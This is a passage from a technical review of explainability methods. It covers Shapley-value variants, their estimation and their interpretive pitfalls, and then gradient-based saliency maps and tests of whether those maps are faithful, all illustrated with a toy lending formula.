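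TreeSHAP also replaced an older shortcut, the Saabas method, which followed a case down each tree and credited each change in the expected output to the feature at that split. This is a Shapley calculation that uses only one order, the order of the splits. For the toy lender, income gets 1 point and savings 4 if the tree splits on income first, but income gets 3 and savings 2 if it splits on savings first. The ranking of the two features therefore depends on which one the tree splits on first.

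"Exact" refers to the arithmetic, and users still have to choose a value function. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) distinguishes three for trees. Baseline SHAP substitutes fixed values for missing features. Background SHAP averages over a set of comparison cases. Path-dependent SHAP needs neither. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, describe the path-dependent version as the most widely used because it is fast, but warn that it can give different explanations for two trees that compute the same function. According to Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default. Two analysts who report "TreeSHAP values" may therefore have used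 different value functions.

Newer algorithms are faster still. Wettenstein and colleagues calculate a feature's Shapley value by letting every other feature join the group independently with probability p, then averaging the feature's expected contribution over all values of p from 0 to 1. For the toy lender, income adds 1 without savings and 3 with them, so its expected contribution is 1 + 2p, which averages 2. For trees, they found that eight fixed values of p were enough to reach the limits of the computer's precision. Their method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, and up to 58 times as fast for interactions between pairs of features. XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, has adopted the code.

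Faster methods can be less accurate. Wettenstein and colleagues note that Linear TreeSHAP, an earlier fast method, is numerically unstable. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) tests for such errors by measuring how far the sum of the values is from the prediction minus the baseline output, a check that any user can run.

### Sampling error

For models other than trees, most users rely on estimates. KernelSHAP calculates its estimates from a random sample of feature subsets, so a second run with a different random seed can give different values. The regression forces the estimates to add up correctly however few subsets it uses, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual values are accurate.

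*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that, for bounded outputs, a number of model runs proportional to d log⁴ d is enough for KernelSHAP's usual error formula to hold. The figure is d log² d for Leverage SHAP, a variant that is more likely to sample the subsets with most influence on the regression. Both grow far more slowly than 2ᵈ. But the constants are unknown, so a user can't work out from this result whether 2,000 subsets are enough for a particular model.

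Most estimators return a single number with no measure of uncertainty, as Gnasso observes. Gnasso provides confidence intervals for a global version of the conditional Shapley value, which measures how much each feature helps to recover the model's predictions across a population. In simulations with 500 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. For single predictions, *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) estimates the variance of KernelSHAP values by bootstrapping, that is, by resampling the subsets already drawn. It also samples subsets without repeats, which performed about as well as an existing method that allows them.

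Running the model on each sampled subset and its complement (the features left out) can reduce the error with little extra computation, because Shapley values depend only on the difference in output between the two sets in each pair. In the toy lender, the outputs for the full and empty sets differ by 5 points, and those for the two one-feature sets differ by 1. The two Shapley values must therefore sum to 5 and differ by 1, so they are 3 and 2.

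*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) combines this pairing with an adaptive choice of subsets. It fits a statistical model to the outputs so far, then tries the pair that this statistical model predicts will most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier adaptive method, ShaplEIG, needed fewer model runs than ordinary sampling, but choosing the subsets could take hours or days. ShapleyOG cuts that time by a factor of up to 1,634. It took less total time than the best non-adaptive estimators when each model run took a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs were enough. If each run takes microseconds, sampling more subsets at random is likely to be a better use of the time.

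### Explanations in milliseconds

A bank that screens card payments can't wait for thousands of model runs on each one. Amortised methods do the heavy computation in advance. *FastSHAP* (2021) trains a second model, the explainer, that takes a case and outputs all its Shapley values in a single pass. The training objective is the weighted regression that KernelSHAP solves, applied across many cases at once. *FastSHAP* reports speed-ups of orders of magnitude over methods that start afresh for every case. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) shows that the explainer can learn from noisy estimates that take little compute, instead of exact values, since random errors tend to cancel out over many training cases.

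*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to fraud detection and other risk models, where production systems must respond within milliseconds. The study compared the explainer's output with KernelSHAP estimates based on many samples. For marginal Shapley values, the two agreed on the most important feature 80% of the time on average, and the top five features overlapped by 86%. For conditional values, which are harder to estimate, the figures were 63% and 78%.

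Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe this fidelity as high, which may well be true for comparing types of explanation. It seems less adequate for an individual customer, because about one in five marginal explanations would give a different main reason from the slower calculation. Some of these disagreements presumably involve two features with nearly equal Shapley values, so their order hardly matters.

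### Reading the charts

Users usually see the values for one prediction as a bar chart, with one bar per feature. A bar points right if its feature raised the output and left if it lowered it. The chart for the toy applicant would start at the average score of 1, with bars of +3 for savings and +2 for income, and end at her score of 6. The bars are in the units of the model's output, which for many classifiers are log-odds, so a bar of 0.5 doesn't mean the probability rose by 50 percentage points.

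*Local Post-Hoc Explanations for Predictive Process Monitoring in Manufacturing* (2020) gives a sound interpretation of a single Shapley value as the contribution of a feature's value to the difference between a particular prediction and the mean prediction. The toy applicant's score is 5 points above the average applicant's, and the Shapley rule attributes 3 of those points to her savings of 3. This does not mean that she would lose 3 points if her savings fell to the average. Her score would then fall by 4 points, to 2 × 1 = 2.

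A global summary combines the Shapley values from many cases. The simplest version is a bar chart of each feature's average absolute Shapley value. This hides how the effect is distributed, since a feature that moves everyone's prediction by 1 gets the same bar as a feature that moves the prediction by 100 for only one person in a hundred.

The SHAP summary plot, also called a beeswarm plot, shows individual cases. Each feature has a row, with one dot per person. The dot's horizontal position is that person's Shapley value for the feature, its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low, and dots pile up where many people have similar Shapley values. Lundberg and colleagues drew one for their mortality model, using 14,407 people. Many medical tests had a long tail of dots to the right, with no matching tail to the left, which means that the test hardly affected most people's predicted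 risk but raised it a great deal for a few. They interpreted this to mean that there are many more ways to die abnormally early than to live abnormally long.

A dependence plot shows one feature's value on the horizontal axis and its Shapley value on the vertical axis. Vertical spread is a sign of interactions. In the mortality model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk by different amounts at different ages, because the model assigns more risk to high blood pressure when it begins early. A plot for the toy lender would show the same pattern. At an income of 2, income's Shapley value is (savings + 1) / 2, which is 1 for an applicant with average savings and 3 for one with savings of 5.

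The same calculation can divide a model's error, rather than its output, among the features. Lundberg and colleagues simulated the deployment of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, and deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but a plot of the error attributed to one of the rooms clearly showed when it began. The plots also revealed a real fault that nobody had noticed, a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records.

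## What a Shapley value does and does not mean

The toy lender's Shapley values of 2 for income and 3 for savings were calculated on the assumption that the two features are independent. Real applicants who earn more usually save more, so the values depend on which applicants are used to fill in unknown savings. Marginal values use all applicants, while conditional values use only those with the same income. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

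### Two ways to fill in an unknown feature

Suppose income and savings are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, and each still has a mean and standard deviation of 1. The applicant has an income of 2 and savings of 3, so her score is still 6. The average score rises from 1 to 1.8 because high incomes now tend to go with high savings.

When only her income is known, the marginal version combines it with the savings of randomly chosen applicants, which average 1. The conditional version uses only applicants who also earn 2. Each standard deviation of extra income predicts 0.8 standard deviations of extra savings, so their savings average 1.8. By the same rule, people with savings of 3 earn 2.6 on average.

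| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Income only | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 |
| Savings only | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2.6 × 3 = 7.8 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

In the marginal version, income adds 0.2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.6. Savings add 1.2 if they come first and 4 if they come second, so their value is 2.6. In the conditional version, income adds 1.8 if it comes first but subtracts 1.8 if it comes second, so its value is 0, and the value for savings is the full 4.2 points.

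Income gets a value of zero here even though the lender uses it, because two effects happen to cancel. An income of 2 counts in an applicant's favor when nothing else is known about them, but it counts against an applicant known to have savings of 3, because people with such savings usually earn more.

Now suppose the lender drops savings from the formula and scores applicants on income alone. The applicant scores 2, against an average of 1. The marginal values are 1 for income and 0 for savings. The conditional values are 0.2 for income and 0.8 for savings, because her savings of 3 would lead us to expect an income of 2.6 if we didn't know her income. If she read the conditional values as reasons for her score, she would conclude that her savings mattered most, although changing her savings would not change her score.

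The marginal version has a different weakness, which is that it can run the model on unrealistic inputs. To work out what savings of 3 contribute alone, it combines them with incomes from the whole population, half of which are below average. Among applicants who really have savings of 3, only about 4 in 1,000 earn less than average. The toy formula works equally well for those few, but a boosted tree or neural network was trained on few people like them, and its output for them may be arbitrary. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with three inputs, the third of which is the product of the other two. Marginal sampling then produces arithmetically impossible inputs. The paper also describes an attack that exploits this weakness, in which a model discriminates on realistic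 cases but not on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates, so its Shapley values don't reveal the discrimination.

Even "marginal" can mean two things. The calculation above draws the unknown features together, as they occur in real people. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list a variant that draws each feature separately, which removes every correlation. Under that variant, the toy lender's starting value falls back to 1 and the Shapley values return to 2 and 3.

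### True to the model or true to the data

The disagreement began with SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations, but KernelSHAP approximated them by marginal sampling, assuming for simplicity that features are independent.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, kept the definition based on the conditional expectation and tried to improve its approximation. They argue that features in observational data are rarely independent, and that ignoring this can produce very wrong explanations even for a linear model. The conditional expectation also has a statistical justification, since it is the best least-squares guess at the model's output when only some of the features are known. They estimate the conditional distributions in several ways, for example by treating the data as jointly normal.

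*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) concluded the opposite, that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. It separates a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Raising a person's real income might well raise her savings, but typing a higher income into the lender's software leaves the savings field unchanged. Marginal values describe the effect of changing the entries, so they require no theory about how income and savings influence each other. On this view, better estimates of the conditional distributions only make the explanation less faithful to the model.

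A feature that the model never uses can receive credit without violating Shapley's dummy axiom. The axiom gives nothing to a player who adds nothing, but it applies to the value function, not to the model. In the conditional version of the income-only lender, learning the applicant's savings raises the expected score from 1 to 2.6, so savings add something to the game even though the formula never uses them.

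*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) concludes that the uniqueness theorem cannot justify any particular version of SHAP, because the theorem holds only for a given value function. In the paper's test, a linear model of diabetes progression used only three of its ten available features, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven.

They also found that conditional values can depend heavily on how an analyst handles sparse data. To estimate the score of people with an income of 2, an analyst would naturally average over everyone in the training data who earns exactly that. If incomes and savings are recorded to the penny, nobody else may match the applicant on either. Every average is then just her own score, and income and savings get 2.1 points each, whatever the formula. Analysts can average over near matches instead, but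 the attributions change with how near a match must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi see no clear way to choose. They prefer to compare each case with a single baseline case, and they prove their own uniqueness theorem for this method, but the user must still choose the baseline.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional values a catch-22. Besides the problem of unrealistic inputs, they show that conditional values depend on which columns the analyst includes. In the lender example with independent features, income gets 2 and savings 3. Suppose the analyst adds a column that repeats each applicant's savings in another currency. The model does not use the new column, so every score stays the same, but the conditional values become 2.33 for income and 1.33 for each savings column. Income now ranks first, and the two savings columns together get 2.67, less than the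 3 that savings got before.

Chen and colleagues think the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the purpose. Their test on loans favoured marginal values, while their test on leukaemia genes favoured conditional ones. The original model in the gene test was a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. When they replaced it with an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, the marginal values also spread the credit. A biologist can therefore change the model and keep the simpler marginal value function, instead of switching to the conditional one.

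Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use, which could help or mislead an auditor. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional values gave credit to body mass index, which the model never received, because it correlates with the features that the model did use. They suggest that this could help to detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a protected characteristic such as race, though an ordinary correlation analysis could too. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor will see the credit and wrongly conclude that the model uses a feature it was designed to exclude. An auditor would also need to check the model's inputs to tell whether it uses the feature itself or only features correlated with it.

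Marginal values measure how the output depends on what someone enters into the model. Conditional values measure how much knowing a feature helps to predict the output for people like those in the data. Gnasso also holds that the two versions estimate different quantities and that neither is better in general. Marginal values are more useful to a rejected applicant, provided the model gives sensible outputs for unusual combinations of features.

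Conditional values are also harder to compute, because they require a distribution for every subset of the features. The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP avoids estimating these distributions and accounts for some of the correlation, but Aas and colleagues found that it could be highly inaccurate when features depend on one another. It also gives zero to features the trees never split on, because the trees contain no information about them, whereas the true conditional values of those features can be nonzero.

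### Causal versions

Some researchers want attributions to reflect how the features cause one another. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Suppose that income causes savings in the toy lender's population, and that nothing else connects them. The only permitted order is then income first, savings second. With the conditional outputs above, income gets 1.8 and savings get 2.4.

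*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders but calculates what would happen if someone changed each feature in the real world. Raising a person's income to 2 would raise her expected savings to 1.8, but giving her savings of 3 would not change her income. Income then gets a Shapley value of 2.4, and savings gets 1.8. The method also splits income's share into a direct effect of 1.6 and an indirect effect of 0.8 through savings.

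| Version | Income × savings | Income only |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.6 and 2.6 | 1 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0 and 4.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Asymmetric, income causes savings | 1.8 and 2.4 | 1 and 0 |
| Causal, income causes savings | 2.4 and 1.8 | 1 and 0 |
| Causal, savings cause income | −0.8 and 5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

Each cell gives the attribution to income and then to savings. The last row assumes instead that savings influence income, perhaps because they earn interest. The lender, the applicant and the correlation are the same, but the attribution to income is now negative. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation of the asymmetric version.

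Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, argue that the asymmetric version never gives a cause credit for what it and its effects contribute jointly, because the cause is always added before them. Their method, DAG-SHAP, divides the credit among the arrows of a causal diagram instead of among the features, but it still needs the diagram to be correct.

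### Problems that remain when features are independent

When features are independent, marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same, but some difficulties of interpretation remain. For example, each explanation starts from the average score, and Kumar and colleagues point out that this may not be anyone's score. If a lender's model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and approves 30% of applicants, each explanation starts from 0.3, a score no applicant can receive.

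Kumar and colleagues also show that comparing with the whole population can produce the same uninformative even split that the toy lender gave with a baseline of zero. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, however far its value is from average. This would happen with the toy lender if its inputs were the distances of income and savings from their means.

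Huang and Marques-Silva make a more radical criticism by comparing Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one set, with no superfluous features, whose values guarantee the model's output whatever the other features are. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents cases in which relevant features have a Shapley value of zero while irrelevant ones do not. Their follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

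Two features are enough to show the problem if the output can be any number. For example, one model returns 1 whenever feature A is present. When A is absent, it returns 0 if B is present and 4 if B is absent. All four combinations are equally common, and the case being explained has both features.

| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

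A's presence guarantees the output of 1, so A is relevant and B is not. But A lowers the expected output by 0.5 if it comes first and raises it by 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. B lowers the expected output by 1 if it comes first and leaves it unchanged if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.5.

How serious this problem is depends on the definition of relevance. B is irrelevant only in the sense that it can't affect the output once A is present. The model does use B in other cases, and someone who knew only that B was present would be right to lower her estimate of the output. Mathematically, Shapley values measure such changes in the expected output, not whether a feature guarantees the output. A user who assumes that the feature with the largest value settled the case may therefore pick the wrong feature.

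*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposes an alternative measure of importance that is consistent with the logical definition. Another option is to keep Shapley's rule but change the value function, so that a set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the example, A then gets 1 and B gets 0. Irrelevant features always get zero with this value function, because a feature can turn an insufficient set into a sufficient one only if it belongs to some minimal set that guarantees the output. However, the resulting values no longer measure how far each feature moved the score.

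### Rankings that change on retraining

All these versions explain a fixed model. But lenders retrain their models, and two training runs on the same data can produce models that predict about equally well but rely on different features. If income and savings are correlated, one model may rely more on income and the other more on savings. Exact Shapley values will then describe each model correctly, but rank income above savings for the first and below it for the second.

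Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about rankings of features by their overall importance. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that retraining might produce.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair, with no ties.

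No ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can reverse the order of two features. The proof is four lines long, and Caraker and colleagues also checked it with the proof assistant Lean. Suppose one model gives income the larger attribution and another gives it to savings. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say income above savings. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models. But a faithful ranking must place savings above income for the second model, which is a contradiction.

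Correlation doesn't appear in these lines, but it makes such reversals likely. In boosted trees, the first tree to split on one of two correlated features uses up much of the signal they share, and later trees fit what is left, so a small early advantage persists. A lasso may keep one of the pair and drop the other. Random forests grow their trees independently, so the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees increases.

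To see how common reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public data sets. They called a data set unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. Fifty-two of the data sets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest. One unstable pair is enough to make a data set count, and data sets with more features have many more pairs, so the figure doesn't mean that 68% of rankings are useless. The data sets also come mainly from a benchmark collection, and teams that remove redundant features before training may see fewer reversals. Caraker and colleagues also tried other model settings on eight of the data sets, and 50% to 75% of those were unstable, depending on the settings.

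In a breast-cancer data set, two measurements of tumour cells, the largest perimeter and the largest area, had a correlation of 0.98 and swapped places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons, close to the maximum possible. A data set of 32,581 LendingClub loans had three correlated pairs but no reversals, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important than the other. High correlation is therefore a warning sign, but the features must also be similarly important for the ranking to flip.

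The effect on individuals can be larger than the effect on overall rankings. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants who were denied, the main reason given would have depended on which model the lender used.

Conditional values have the same problem. If two features have equal effects and play the same part in the causal structure, any model that favours one has an equally accurate counterpart that favours the other, and the two features' conditional values swap between the models. For the income-only lender, conditional values give income 1.8 times as much weight as savings on average across the population, and a savings-only lender would reverse this. Computing Shapley values more precisely doesn't help, because the models themselves differ.

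Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains several models, averages the size of each feature's Shapley values across them, and reports a tie between two features when neither consistently ranks higher. In simulations with correlated features, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals from 16–19% to 3–4%. Closely matched features require more models: the perimeter and area measurements still swapped places 29.8% of the time with 25 models, and stopped only with 50. Combining correlated features before reporting them, as Aas and colleagues suggest, takes less computation. The applicant would then see one figure for income and savings together.

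Shapley values averaged over retrained models describe what models of this kind tend to learn from the data, rather than how one model made a particular decision. This is useful to a scientist looking for important variables or a bank reviewing its training procedure. It is less useful to a rejected applicant, who was scored by only one model. If that model relied on her income and most of the other 24 relied on her savings, the average would be more stable than the model's own Shapley values but would explain her rejection less accurately.

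## Saliency maps: how they are computed and tested

LIME and Shapley values require running the model many times on altered inputs, and even a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features to alter. Saliency methods avoid most of these runs by using derivatives, which measure how a network's output responds to small changes in its inputs. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, can compute them for every pixel in a single backward pass, but the user needs access to the network's internals.

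### The gradient

An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat", and picks the class with the highest score. If S is the score for one class and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the gradient map gives that pixel the value

Mᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

This is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel becomes very slightly brighter.

For the toy lender's applicant, with an income of 2 and savings of 3, the gradient is (3, 2), the same slopes that LIME gave with a very narrow kernel. The gradient ranks income above savings, whereas the Shapley values measured from the average applicant rank savings above income.

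Turning a gradient into a picture involves further choices. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, note that a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient, because brightening the ball makes it harder to see, while a white ball on a dark background has a positive one. They found that ignoring the signs gave clearer maps for photographs. The signs are informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in the standard data set. They also cap the most extreme 1% of values, because a few outlying pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black.

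Raw gradient maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may really depend on scattered pixels, in which case the map is accurate and merely ugly. Or the derivatives may fluctuate so sharply that their values at any one point mean little. In support of the second, they moved in tiny steps between two images that nobody could tell apart, and one pixel's derivatives changed considerably on the way although the network classified every image correctly. Their method, SmoothGrad, therefore averages the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

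SmoothGrad = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

The SmoothGrad paper recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. These settings were chosen by how coherent the maps looked, which may differ from how faithful they are. For the toy lender, SmoothGrad still gives (3, 2), because each slope equals the value of the other feature and the noise averages out.

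Some of the noise comes from how the network was trained. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered to fool them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adversarial training concentrated the gradient on fewer pixels, raising an index of concentration from 0.49 to 0.68. But accuracy on normal images fell from 90.9% to 80.5%, and the maps became slightly more likely to change when the output hardly did.

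### Saturation, and the need for a baseline

A gradient can be zero for a feature that produced the whole output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give this example:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x raised the output from 0 to 1. Researchers call this saturation. In a lender's model, it would affect any feature that stops adding points to the score above some level. For an applicant far above that level, the feature's gradient would be 0, even though the feature raised the applicant's score.

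One common variant multiplies each derivative by its input, giving xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. For a linear model without a constant term, these products are the features' contributions and add up to the score. The variant doesn't help with the saturated function, where the product is 2 × 0 = 0. For the toy lender, the products are 2 × 3 = 6 for income and 3 × 2 = 6 for savings, which add up to 12, twice the score of 6. Smilkov and colleagues note that if the software encodes black as 0, a black ball on a white background can never appear on the map, even if the network recognised the ball correctly.

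Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, which collects the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the output's average slope with respect to the feature along the line, and the first bracket is how far the feature moves from its baseline. Between 0 and 2, the saturated function has a slope of 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½, so x's attribution is ½ × 2 = 1, and x now gets full credit. The attributions always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. In practice, software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

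| Method | Income | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or SmoothGrad | 3 | 2 | – |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The last two rows match the toy lender's Shapley values for the same baselines because the formula multiplies two features. The two methods can give different results for other formulas. Suppose a lender's score is the lower of income and savings, and an applicant has an income of 1 and savings of 3. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the whole point to income, because income is the lower of the two all along the line. Shapley values give each feature half a point. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function as an example and call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

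Integrated gradients requires a choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition, because most networks give it a score near zero. But a pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, so the black ball is still missing from the saliency map.

### Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation

Grad-CAM works with regions instead of single pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter detects a pattern and produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that shows where the pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps A¹, A² and so on from the last convolutional layer and combines them in three steps.

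1. For each feature map k, average the derivative of the class score over all Z cells of the grid: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
2. Multiply each feature map by its weight αₖ and add them up, cell by cell.
3. Replace negative totals with zero, so that the map is max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ).

Suppose one feature map responds to fur, with a weight of 0.5 for the class "dog", and another responds to grass, with a weight of −0.2. A cell with a fur value of 4 and a grass value of 5 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. A cell with the same grass value but no fur gets −1, which becomes 0. The finished map therefore shows only the cells where evidence for the class outweighs evidence against it.

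The original paper, *Grad-CAM* (2016), presents the method as a way to generalise an earlier one, CAM, without changing or retraining the network. The last layer's grid is much coarser than the image, so the software stretches it to fit, which produces a blurred patch of colour. The toy lender has no convolutional layers, so Grad-CAM can't be applied to it.

Guided backpropagation produces much sharper pictures. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, z). On the backward pass, guided backpropagation discards every negative gradient that reaches a ReLU. Multiplying its map by the Grad-CAM map gives Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did worst in the best-known test of saliency maps.

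### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

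Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even after most of the network's learned weights had been randomized. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how similarity was measured. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized if the signs of the values were kept, but the maps stayed similar if the signs were ignored. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or something close to it, so the outlines in the image remain visible whatever the gradient is.

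In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such networks do no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten 0, the guided backpropagation map still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, and a person could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, produced pictures much like some of the maps without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues explain this using a network with one convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which surrounding units are active. Pixels in a uniform area have the same pattern of active units and so the same gradient, while pixels on an edge have a different one. So edges can stand out in a gradient map even if the network's filter is random.

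*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) replies that the outcome depends on the task. A digit is the only object in its image, so a random network and a trained one might both respond to it, and their similar maps could both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right answer was known and differed from what a random network would highlight. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a certain group of classes. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both halves for an untrained one. On these tasks guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. The evidence is mainly example maps, but a few clear ones are enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network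 has learned. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

Comparing maps also has problems. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noted that guided backpropagation does badly in tests that randomize the network's weights. But when they blurred the 30 regions that each method rated highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation identified the regions that mattered to the network much better than the gradient or Integrated Gradients did. So did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.

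They give two reasons. First, a standard measure of image similarity is close to its minimum when two maps are unrelated noise. A method that produced pure noise would therefore get an excellent score, and raw gradients are noisy. Second, a network with random upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If those layers don't respond to a patch of plain lake surface, the patch can't affect the output before or after the upper layers are randomized, and a faithful map should leave it dark both times. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In one such network, replacing the weights of a single layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should barely have changed.

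Binder and several co-authors helped to develop LRP, which benefits from this argument, but the point about noise follows from the formula for the similarity measure. They accept that a map should respond when the network changes. They advise using the test to decide whether a method responds at all, and never to rank the methods that do.

### Shifting the inputs

The opposite test changes the input values but keeps every prediction the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network by adjusting the constants in the first layer to compensate. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit.

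The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gave different ones. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave identical maps when the shift was constant, because the baseline shifted with the data. When the shift was a chequered pattern, the maps differed and the pattern appeared in them. Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift from a hand-drawn cat, to show that someone could choose in advance what a misleading map would look like.

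The toy lender example shows the same effect. Suppose the lender records income and savings as differences from the average, so the applicant's values become 1 and 2, and changes the formula to (income + 1) × (savings + 1). Her score is still 6 and the gradient is still (3, 2). But gradient times input changes from 6 and 6 to 3 and 4. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero changes from 3 and 3 to 2 and 3, because zero used to mean someone with no income or savings and now means the average applicant.

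For Integrated Gradients, this problem comes down to the choice of baseline. The method uses only gradients and the input's distance from the baseline, so the attributions stay the same if the baseline shifts along with the data. The practical danger is software that sets the baseline to zero by default, because what zero represents depends on how the data were preprocessed.

### Deleting pixels

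Neither of these tests measures whether the highlighted pixels mattered to the prediction. Deletion tests, like the one Telnoff and colleagues ran on scanned pages, try to measure this by removing the top-ranked pixels first. But an image full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because of the holes themselves.

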